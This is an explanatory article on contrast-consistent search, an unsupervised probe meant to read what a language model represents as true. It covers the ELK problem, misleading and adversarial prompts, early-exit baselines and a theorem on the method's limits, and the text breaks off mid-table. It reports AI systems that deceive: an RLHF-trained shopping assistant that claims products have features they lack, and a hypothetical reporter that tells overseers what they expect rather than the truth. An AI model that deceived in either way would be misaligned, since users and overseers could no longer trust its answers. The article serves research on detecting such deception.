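# Contrast-Consistent Search under Misleading Prompts: Does an Unsupervised Probe Find the Truth or Someone's Opinion?

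## What contrast-consistent search is and the problem it addresses

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tells true answers from false ones by examining the numbers a language model computes while it reads them. It needs no examples marked as true or false, and it doesn't use the answer the model itself would give. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced the method in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wrote out each of a set of yes-no questions twice, once with "Yes" attached and once with "No", and fitted a very small classifier that had to give the two versions opposite verdicts.

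People who build or oversee language models would like to know when a model's answer differs from what the model has worked out internally, especially on questions whose answers nobody can check. Burns and colleagues reported that contrast-consistent search (CCS) stayed accurate when a prefix of absurd answers made one model's own answers worse. But later experiments produced classifiers that tracked the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth. Judging between these results requires knowing what CCS optimises and what problem it was designed to address.

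### How output can part from internal representation

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of human writing. This objective favors true statements only indirectly. Where people often write the false claim that humans use a tenth of their brains, a model that predicts well will produce it too.

The same training also makes facts useful to the model. Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which announces a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects because they help it predict the next frame. The model learns velocities as a by-product, without being trained to output them, and researchers call such information "latent knowledge". Burns and colleagues similarly guess that a model that predicts text well may come to represent whether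 a statement is true, even when the most likely continuation is false, because the statement's truth bears on what comes next.

A second source of false output is training on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the training favours the convincing one. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes reward models as widely recognised to often score polished, confident answers above correct ones, but it assumes this as the starting point of a mathematical model and offers no measurements to support it.

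In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often an AI shopping assistant claimed that a product had a feature the customer wanted. They picked the cheapest of three products and varied whether the assistant knew that it had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or had no information about it. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of the cases with missing information and in 11.8% of the cases where it was absent. After RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction, these figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%.

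Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it about the same matter in a multiple-choice question and measuring the probability of the first token of its reply. These estimates moved much less than the model's claims did, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. The evidence is suggestive, but an answer probability is still a kind of output. The experiment shows that two ways of questioning the same model gave diverging results after training, but it doesn't show what the model's internal numbers contain.

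Burns and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective rather than the model's abilities, so they doubt that larger models will fix it. They expect it to get worse as models take on subjects that human raters don't understand well enough to judge. They propose examining the model's internal activations instead of its output.

### Activations, probes and labels

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, which the next layer takes as its input. These lists are the model's activations, or hidden states. One can picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

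A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe the most studied kind, the linear probe, as a logistic regression on the activations of a single layer and token. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space. If true and false statements are separated along some direction in that space, that direction is a truth direction, and a linear probe can use it to tell them apart.

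Training is usually supervised, meaning the researcher labels each example with the correct answer and adjusts the weights until the probe reproduces the labels. Recent probes for detecting deception are still trained this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts, each labeled according to whether it contains a statement the model believes to be false.

To get those labels, the researchers had to decide what a model believes. They say this is difficult in general, so they use working criteria. A model counts as believing a statement if the preceding text contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once an incentive to deny it is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Most of their training data relies on evidence in the text, because the transcript alone is then enough to determine the label.

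That is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it relies on choosing cases that somebody can settle. Burns and colleagues were interested in cases where people cannot tell which answers are right. Human labels for those cases will contain mistakes, and a supervised probe will learn to reproduce them. An unsupervised method receives only the activations, so it has no labeling errors to copy.

The natural baseline for any probe is the model's own zero-shot accuracy, which is how often its most probable answer is correct when the prompt contains no worked examples. A probe that beats this baseline has extracted information from the activations that the model's ordinary answers do not convey.

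### Eliciting latent knowledge

A year before CCS, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center described the problem with human labels in a general form. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they ask how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. This problem is usually called ELK.

The running example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery using a predictor, a model that takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that seem to end well. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and in some of these the video looks fine because something has gone wrong with the camera. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, then steals the diamond. To predict the video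 correctly, the predictor has to represent the screen somewhere in its computation, but the people watching see a diamond on a pedestal.

Christiano and colleagues would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there, so they imagine adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. They would train it on easy scenes, where people can see what happened, and hope that its answers stay honest on hard ones. This training could produce either of two very different reporters. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that concerns the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer.

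| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber hides the theft behind a screen | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, because the labellers would get the third wrong. The reporters agree on those two rows, so they have the same training error and the data gives the honest one no advantage. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower training error, because it predicts those mistakes and the direct translator does not.

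Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what it means for a model to "know" something, but they give three informal signs. The question should be about something concrete in the world, the model should understand the words in it, and some feature of the model's computation should be robustly correlated with the fact, with that correlation explaining why the model performs well. They chose cases like the hidden theft because it meets all three. They want a training method that works in every case anyone can imagine, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find one case in which it would fail.

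One proposal they examined, which bears directly on CCS, was to penalise a reporter whose answers on different inputs are inconsistent. They suspected that a dishonest reporter could also learn to look consistent, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still give the direct translator an advantage.

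Burns and colleagues cite ELK as stating the problem they address, but they treat it as an experimental question about existing models rather than a worst-case puzzle. In their version, the language model replaces the predictor and the probe replaces the reporter. The consistency check, between a statement and its negation, is about the simplest one available.

### Training the probe

CCS starts from a trained model, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and a set of questions that each have two mutually exclusive answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" or whether a film review is positive or negative. The researcher first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that are identical except for the answer at the end. For the review "I loved this movie.", both texts ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, but one ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". Burns and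 colleagues write x+ for the version with the first answer ("Yes", for simplicity) and x- for the version with the second ("No"). The model then processes both finished texts, one with the right answer and one with the wrong answer, without generating anything, and the researcher records its activations at the last token, normally in the last layer.

In each pair, one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is much easier to find. A probe that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly consistent about negation, even though it would answer "Yes" to every question.

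The remedy is to normalise the two groups separately. The researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts with their own average:

normalised φ(x+) = φ(x+) - μ+

normalised φ(x-) = φ(x-) - μ-

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for a text, and μ+ and μ- are the averages over the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. Suppose one entry in the list is always 5 for "Yes" texts and -5 for "No" texts. Its averages are 5 and -5, so after the subtraction it is 0 for every text and a probe cannot use it. Now suppose another entry is 1 for true texts and -1 for false ones, and "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. Both of its averages are 0, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. Subtracting a single average over all the texts would not remove the first entry's difference, because it would still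 be 5 in one group and -5 in the other.

The fix has limits. Subtracting an average removes a shift that is the same for every question, and if the effect of the final word varies from question to question, some of it stays behind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, accordingly describe the normalisation as removing the "Yes"/"No" difference only partly. (Both groups of researchers also rescale the activations, by slightly different formulas. Burns and colleagues regard that step as inessential.)

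Next comes the probe itself, which has the same form as the linear probe described earlier:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

The vector θ holds one weight for each entry in the normalised activations, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The same θ and b apply to both members of a pair. CCS treats p(x) as the probability that the text x is true.

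In supervised training the labels would now determine θ and b. CCS replaces them with a loss, a quantity to make as small as possible, that refers only to the probe's own outputs. Its first part is the consistency loss:

[p(x+) - (1 - p(x-))]^2

This expresses negation consistency, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and of its negation add up to one. If "Yes" has probability 0.9, then "No" should have 0.1, and the loss grows with the square of the discrepancy. Taken alone, the rule is too easy to satisfy. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text obeys it exactly and says nothing about any question. Hence the second part, the confidence loss:

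min{p(x+), p(x-)}^2

This part is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. It would also be useless alone, since a probe could satisfy it by calling both answers false. The CCS loss is the sum of the two parts, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose the probe gives p(x+) = 0.9 and p(x-) = 0.2 for a pair. Consistency would require p(x+) to be 1 - 0.2 = 0.8, so the probe is off by 0.1 and the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04 and the total loss is 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 for both texts has no consistency loss, but its confidence loss is 0.25, so its total loss is five times as large.

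To answer a question after training, the researcher combines two estimates of the probability of "Yes": p(x+), which comes directly from the "Yes" text, and 1 - p(x-), which comes from the "No" text. They need not agree exactly, so CCS takes their average,

½[p(x+) + (1 - p(x-))]

and classifies the question by whether the result exceeds 0.5. In the example this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The same arithmetic for some other pairs shows what the loss rewards:

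| p(x+) | p(x-) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total loss | "Yes" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The formula has a small flaw in that it favours lower probabilities for no good reason. The pair 0.2 and 0.7 and the pair 0.3 and 0.8 both miss a sum of one by 0.1, but the first pair has a loss of 0.05 and the second a loss of 0.10, because the confidence loss depends only on the lower number. Farquhar and colleagues noticed this and used a symmetrical version in their experiments.

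Burns and colleagues trained each probe from random weights for 1,000 passes over the data, repeated this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. That choice didn't use labels either. Training is quick because the probe has only one weight per activation plus a constant.

Burns and colleagues state that their method requires the activations to already contain a direction that separates true from false, one that a supervised probe could find given labels. The model must therefore be able to judge whether a statement is true, and must do so while reading it. They say it is unclear when both conditions hold. They also expected few other features of a model to be consistent across negation in the way truth is, but Farquhar and colleagues dispute this.

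### Which side is "true"

The first and last rows of the table of losses have the same total because swapping the two probabilities changes neither part of the loss. A probe that gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.2 to wrong ones therefore has the same loss as one that gives 0.2 to right answers and 0.9 to wrong ones. CCS divides the questions into two clusters. If all goes well, the right answer is "Yes" in one cluster and "No" in the other, but the training doesn't determine which is which.

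Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test questions and reported the better accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues, who do the same, call this step "truth-disambiguation". It uses labels, but only to make a single choice for each evaluation. A probe that scores 40% under one assignment scores 60% under the other, so no probe can score below 50%, whereas the model's own answers can. This inflates the reported accuracy of probes that are close to guessing. It hardly matters for a probe that is right four times out of five, because a couple of dozen labelled questions would almost certainly have been enough to choose the correct assignment.

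Burns and colleagues also describe a way to use conjunctions to tell, in principle, which cluster is the true one without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" in different clusters. If the clusters correspond to truth and falsehood, exactly one of the statements is true, so "cats are mammals and 22+59=237" must be false, regardless of which one is true. The cluster where the probe puts this conjunction is then the false one. Joining the statements with "or" gives a true statement, which identifies the true cluster.

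The procedure requires a model that keeps track of compound statements and a probe that still works on them. It also assumes that the clusters reflect truth. Someone who rejects one of two claims will also reject their conjunction, so if the probe had picked up a particular person's opinions, the procedure would still separate the claims that person accepts from the ones they reject.

### The methods CCS competes with

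Burns and colleagues compared CCS with several other methods, including zero-shot prediction, which picks whichever of the two answers the model finds more probable. If an answer is longer than one token, the method averages the log probability over its tokens. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so the researchers also used a calibrated version, which moves the decision threshold until the model gives each answer half of the time. This suits their data, which they had balanced so that each answer was correct equally often. Calibration raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average, so CCS should be compared with the calibrated version.

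Logistic regression, trained with the correct labels on the activations of both texts in each pair, serves as a supervised ceiling. It indicates roughly how well a linear classifier can do on these activations when it is trained on labels.

Two other methods are unsupervised, like CCS, but do not use the negation rule. Both rely on the texts in a contrast pair being almost the same, so that the difference between their activations should be closely related to truth. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The PCA baseline, which Burns and colleagues introduced alongside CCS, subtracts the activations of one text in each pair from those of the other, finds the direction of greatest variation among these differences, and splits the questions at zero along it. K-means, which Farquhar and colleagues added, groups points into clusters. With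 two clusters, it places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Neither method identifies which of its two groups is the true one, so both need the same disambiguation step as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also included a probe with random weights, which learns nothing from the data, as a minimum for comparison.

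### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six older models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) on ten existing datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The tasks included judging whether a review is favourable, identifying the topic of a news item, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the ending of a short story, and choosing which of two ways of doing a household task would work. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They phrased each task in nine different ways on average.

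| Accuracy in % | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

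The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions, which inflates its zero-shot score. Across the other five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prediction and 83.7% for the supervised ceiling. Its accuracy also varied about half as much across phrasings of a task as that of calibrated zero-shot prediction.

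The striking part of the result was that an unsupervised probe could get this far at all. Its lead over the models' own answers is more modest and quite uneven. The lead is 12.7 points on T5, which accounts for more than half of the average gain, but only about two points on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA. On RoBERTa, CCS does worse than the model. CCS also closes only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot accuracy and the ceiling. Some of the remaining gap may come from information about truth that CCS fails to find, and some from task-specific details that logistic regression learns from the labels.

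The choice of questions matters more for interpreting what the probe has found. All ten datasets consist of questions people can answer, like the first two rows of the vault table, and the accuracies measure agreement with answers people supplied. A probe for what the model represents as true and a probe for what a person would say is true would score about the same on these questions, so the 71.2% accuracy doesn't show which one this probe is.

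## The misleading-prompt experiment

Burns and colleagues used a prompt to try to make the model's output wrong while its internal representation stayed right, which would be a more telling test than these ordinary questions. After a run of false statements, a language model should predict more of them. If a prompt opens with incorrectly answered questions, the model should answer the next one incorrectly too, even if it represents the right answer internally. A probe that reads this representation should then stay accurate even as the model's own answers get worse.

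Burns and colleagues wrote a prefix of seven short questions with absurd answers. According to the prefix, life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and belonged to the Social Democratic Party of Germany, telescopes work using beams that the eye emits, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The other two questions, which have no right answer, ask for the square root of banana (answered 42) and the number of squigs in a bonk (answered 3). Burns and colleagues put this prefix in front of every question in their ten datasets and repeated their measurements.

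None of the seven questions resembles the test questions, which ask about things like the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news item. For the prompt to work as intended, a model would have to infer a general policy of answering wrongly and apply it to a different kind of task.

### Results by model

Each cell shows the percent accuracy without the prefix and then with it, averaged over datasets and phrasings. As before, the mean excludes T0.

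| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 → 65.6 | 76.3 → 75.5 | 56.0 → 59.2 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 80.4 → 70.9 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 67.2 → 65.4 |
| CCS | 62.1 → 62.2 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 77.6 → 75.0 | 71.2 → 71.2 |
| PCA baseline | 65.7 → 65.6 | 77.0 → 77.4 | 60.8 → 61.1 | 68.3 → 69.4 | 78.8 → 76.7 | 65.3 → 64.6 | 70.1 → 70.0 |
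| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 → 79.5 | 86.1 → 86.3 | 78.1 → 79.1 | 84.6 → 86.3 | 89.8 → 90.1 | 90.5 → 90.3 | 83.7 → 84.3 |

The well-known result is for UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions. The prefix lowered its zero-shot accuracy by 9.5 points, while CCS gained 1.7. The prefix hardly hurt the other models' answers. GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose by 3.2 points. DeBERTa's fell by 0.8 points and CCS fell by 3.1, which left the two level. Averaged over all models except UnifiedQA and T0, the prefix raised zero-shot accuracy slightly, from 63.9% to 64.1%, and lowered CCS accuracy by about half a point. UnifiedQA therefore accounts for the entire decline in average zero-shot accuracy.

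Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of an average over all datasets is at most about 0.8 points. The fall in UnifiedQA's accuracy is far too large to be sampling noise. The small gain for CCS might be noise, but the claim of robustness requires only that CCS's accuracy not fall.

The last two rows of the table help explain the robustness. The supervised ceiling on UnifiedQA didn't change, so the activations still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. The PCA baseline, which never uses the negation rule, lost only 2.1 points and ended almost six points above the model's own answers. It seems that the prefix left these activations mostly intact, and that a reasonable method of reading them would have looked robust even without the CCS loss.

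The test was also fairly easy for the probes. Burns and colleagues say the set-up was the same as in their main experiment, which implies that they trained new probes on texts with the prefix and then tested them on more such texts. Since the prefix is always the same, subtracting the averages removes any constant shift it causes in the activations.

### Encoder and decoder activations

UnifiedQA has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer token by token, using what the encoder computed. Burns and colleagues could take activations from either. For the encoder version, they gave the encoder both the question and the candidate answer and left the decoder empty. For the decoder version, they gave the question to the encoder and the candidate answer to the decoder. They then used whichever version generally reached the lower CCS loss, a choice that needs no labels.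 This was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.

The UnifiedQA figures for CCS in the table come from the encoder. On decoder activations, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as it lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers. The choice between encoder and decoder activations changed CCS accuracy by about one point without the prefix and by ten points with it.

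Burns and colleagues conclude that activations further from the output are more robust and less closely tied to what the model will answer. Their finding that CCS does better on the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than on the last ones is consistent with this. But the encoder and decoder versions differ in more than their distance from the output. The model only reads a finished text in the encoder version, whereas in the decoder version the candidate answer sits where the model would normally produce its own, which is the situation in which the prefix hurt performance. We can't tell from this comparison which difference protected the probe.

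This matters because anyone using CCS on questions without known answers has to choose a location without seeing the accuracies. Here the unsupervised loss happened to be lower at the robust location, but the loss doesn't measure robustness. GPT-J, like most later language models, has no separate encoder to probe instead.

### How misleading was the prefix?

Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that the models behaved in much the same way when the prefix was filled with correct answers. They suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy because it makes the prompt unlike the model's usual input, in which case it matters little that the answers are false.

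Burns and colleagues then looked for evidence that UnifiedQA was imitating the prefix after all. They averaged the probability the model gave each possible next token across film reviews from the IMDB dataset, and listed the top 100 tokens. Without the prefix, the labels "positive" and "negative" came first, and their synonyms were also on the list. With the prefix, the most probable tokens had nothing to do with sentiment. Many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. The two labels were still in the top 100, but their synonyms were not. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was producing false text by imitating its context.

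The shift toward numbers is good evidence of imitation, but the model seems to have imitated the form of the answers. A number in reply to a question about a film review is irrelevant rather than false. A correct prefix that gives life expectancy as a number might make numbers just as likely, but the comparison covers only the absurd prefix and no prefix. The zero-shot score also ignores numbers, since it compares only the probabilities of the two candidate answers. UnifiedQA was still right 70.9% of the time by that score, while a model that had adopted a policy of answering wrongly would score below 50%.

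"Misleading" therefore describes the prefix's purpose better than its effect. An irrelevant block of text made one model worse at choosing between two answers but did not affect a probe on that model's encoder. This shows that the probe was robust to a distraction. It is weak evidence about the case Burns and colleagues had in mind, in which a model works out the right answer and then gives the wrong one because the context calls for it.

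### Other evidence that CCS does not copy the output

A second experiment removed the useful output altogether. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks in text. When such a model reads a text without blanks, its most likely output at each position is the token already there. They also put the label, positive or negative, at the start of each text and the review after it. The output at the last position therefore mostly reflects the last word of the review, which carries little information about whether the label was right.

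On 1,000 new Amazon reviews, split as before into training and test questions, CCS reached 93.7%. For comparison, Burns and colleagues measured how much the model's output at the last position favoured "positive" over "negative" in each of the two texts, then subtracted one result from the other. With calibration, this gave 71.6%, so CCS had clearly found information that this output did not supply.

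The experiment has two limitations. Amazon reviews are an easy dataset, on which CCS also scores about 94% with the ordinary version of DeBERTa. And the output was poor because of how the researchers posed the question, not because the text favoured the wrong answer. The experiment rules out a probe that merely repeats the output, but it leaves open whether the probe would follow the truth if the text did favour a wrong answer.

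Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other one. A probe that had only learned which label was more often correct in one dataset should fail on a task with different labels. The transferred probes usually did about as well as probes trained on the test task. Training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained separately on each.

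This transfer between tasks suggests that the models represent something common to them, and that CCS can find it. It is less clear that the common feature is truth. A feature that tracks whether an answer fits the question, or whether a typical reader would accept it, would transfer from reviews to news topics just as well. The scoring also doesn't penalize a probe whose "true" side flips between tasks.

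In a Stanford course project, *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, Byun and Baker used a fine-tuned RoBERTa model to classify reviews and tried to pick out the answers that could be trusted. On IMDB, when 99% of the accepted answers had to be right, the best filter based on the model's output could accept only 8% of the answers, while the best filter based on CCS accepted 29%. On Amazon reviews, filters based on the output had to reject about half of the answers to reach 90% accuracy, while a CCS filter had to reject only 3%.

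Part of this gain comes from CCS being 4 to 10 points more accurate than the model on these two datasets. Byun and Baker also raise the possibility that CCS substitutes for fine-tuning, since their RoBERTa model had no training in question answering and the probe in effect adds a layer that adapts it to the task. Similarly, according to a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, a study of why models' outputs and probes disagree, hidden knowledge is probably the wrong explanation when any probe beats the model. The probe and the output rely on different pathways through the model, and they are calibrated differently because the probe has learned from many examples while the model answers without any. CCS uses no labels, but it is also trained on hundreds of questions from the task before it is tested.

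### Prompts that do change the answer

*Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting* describes a follow-up by a group in the AI Safety Hub Labs programme, who used blunter prompts on the same families of models, apart from T0. They trained the probes on ordinary texts and tested them on altered ones, which is a harder test than using the same prefix for both. Two alterations added the question "What is the incorrect answer?", one before the original question and one after it. The other two added a statement beforehand that one of the choices was a particular answer, which was wrong in one version and right in the other.

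These prompts worked much better. For every model except GPT-J, which started out barely above guessing, at least one prompt cut zero-shot accuracy by more than 25 points and brought it below 50%. The most striking case was again UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 85% to 27% when the request for the incorrect answer came first, while CCS went from 81% to 80%. The probe and the model now disagreed on 70% of the questions, and the probe was right in 86% of those disagreements. On unaltered questions they disagreed 24% of the time and the probe was right in only 51% of those cases, so disagreement alone was not a sign of a false answer.

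This looks like the result that the 2022 prefix was supposed to produce. But when the prompt asks for the incorrect answer, a model that gives the wrong label is following the prompt. Taken literally, the true member of each contrast pair is now the one that ends in the wrong label, so a probe for the truth of the whole text should have switched to it. This probe kept choosing the label that fits the original question. The group suggests that the probe ignores the added request because it picks up whatever in the activations most resembles its training texts. That would explain the robustness without reference to what the model believes.

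On other models, the trained probes generally lost accuracy whenever the model did, but lost less. On DeBERTa, stating the wrong answer beforehand brought every method below 31%, including the supervised probe. Mentioning an answer was enough to reverse the verdicts of probes trained with or without labels. Scores below 31% also mean that the researchers did not choose again, for each altered prompt, which side of the probe counted as true.

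### Reading answers from earlier layers

The difference between encoder and decoder activations suggests a simpler remedy than a probe, which is to take the model's answer from an earlier layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested this with prompts whose falsehood did affect the model's answers. Before each question they placed up to 40 worked examples of the same task. In one condition all the labels were correct, and in the other they were all swapped consistently so that, for instance, every positive review was labelled negative. They used 14 text classification datasets and 11 models.

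With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower after swapped labels than after correct ones. Random labels lowered accuracy about half as much. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples taught, which means it was copying the error rather than making unrelated mistakes. The swapped and correct prompts differ only in whether the labels are right, so the false labels must have caused the drop, but the 2022 prefix did not pass this test.

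To read an answer from an earlier layer, Halawi and colleagues used a method known as the logit lens. A model normally turns its last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token by normalising them and multiplying them by a fixed matrix W_U. The logit lens applies the same operation to the activations h_ℓ of an earlier layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

This amounts to stopping the model early and requires no training or labels. In the early layers, correct and swapped examples led to about the same accuracy. At a certain depth, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, the accuracies diverged, and accuracy after swapped examples fell from there on. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking".

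The following table shows average accuracies in percent for the full model and for a version without its late layers. Some of the tasks have more than two labels, so guessing would score below 50%.

| Model | Swapped labels, full model | Swapped labels, early exit | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
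| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

For GPT-J the gain is ten points, a little over a third of the drop caused by the false labels. For the other two models it is within two standard errors of zero. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Removing five heads that copied labels from the examples closed 38.9% of GPT-J's gap on average and did little harm when the examples were correct. So at least in GPT-J, some of the imitation of false text happens late in the network and in a few identifiable heads.

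These results suggest that the model's final answer is too weak a baseline for CCS. Some of a probe's advantage may come from reading inner activations, which the logit lens can also do. Halawi and colleagues argue that success with the logit lens is also more meaningful than success with a probe, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can find information that the model never uses. The logit lens finds only what lies along directions that the model later converts into its answer, so it will miss information stored in any other form, and a probe could still have an advantage there.

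The size of that advantage is unsettled. Neither Burns and colleagues nor Halawi and colleagues compared CCS with early exit on the same prompts. On GPT-J, CCS led the model's own answers by 5.7 points without the 2022 prefix but by only 2.0 points with it, so a small gain from early exit would erase the lead under the prefix. On UnifiedQA, CCS led by almost 13 points under the prefix, but Halawi and colleagues tested no models that, like UnifiedQA, have a separate encoder.

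Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, added early-exit baselines to the original CCS experiments to find out where CCS adds value. They do not quantify its remaining advantage in the abstract. They also investigated why CCS does poorly on models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-J, and improved its accuracy there by replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen.

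The same workshop paper uses the conjunction test to make CCS fully unsupervised. The test needs probes that stay accurate on compound statements, and *CCS on compound sentences*, an online research note, gives some reason to doubt that they do. It reports about 500 evaluations on pairs of TruthfulQA answers joined with "and" or "or". TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones, and vice versa. Llama 3 70B showed some transfer between the two.

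### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the prefix test on a model from 2024 to 2026, although a small one would be easy to miss. The 83.8% figure still comes from a single model from 2020.

Researchers have run CCS on more recent benchmarks without trying to mislead the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 67.0% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 53.0% on Alpaca. These scores are for the best layer and the better of the two true/false assignments, so 53.0% is close to guessing. Accuracy varied considerably between layers, so choosing where to read the activations is difficult, as it was for UnifiedQA. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) come closer to the original question in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They study how related sentences change the verdicts of truth probes, and in which parts of a model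 this effect is strongest.

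## Why consistency across negation does not single out truth

CCS relies on the claim by Burns and colleagues that few features of a language model other than truth are consistent across negation. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss places no restriction on which answers a probe gives. Two philosophers had made a related argument about half a year earlier.

### Any set of answers can reach zero loss

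Take any rule h that assigns each question q either 1, for "Yes", or 0, for "No". The rule needn't have anything to do with truth, and tossing a coin for each question would do. Theorem 1 of Farquhar and colleagues concerns a probe that copies the rule on the "Yes" text and reverses it on the "No" text:

p(x+) = h(q)

p(x-) = 1 - h(q)

The theorem states that this probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and that its answers to the questions are exactly those of h. To prove it, one only has to put the two values into the formulas for the loss and the "Yes" score:

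consistency loss = [h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))]^2 = [h(q) - h(q)]^2 = 0

confidence loss = min{h(q), 1 - h(q)}^2 = 0

"Yes" score = ½[h(q) + (1 - (1 - h(q)))] = h(q)

The second line holds because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so the smaller of h(q) and 1 - h(q) is always 0.

Suppose a character in a story knows about cats and arithmetic but thinks that whales are fish and that the sun goes around the earth. The table compares a probe for the true answers with a probe for this character's answers.

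| Question | True answer | Truth probe: p(x+), p(x-) | Character's answer | Character probe: p(x+), p(x-) | Loss of each probe |
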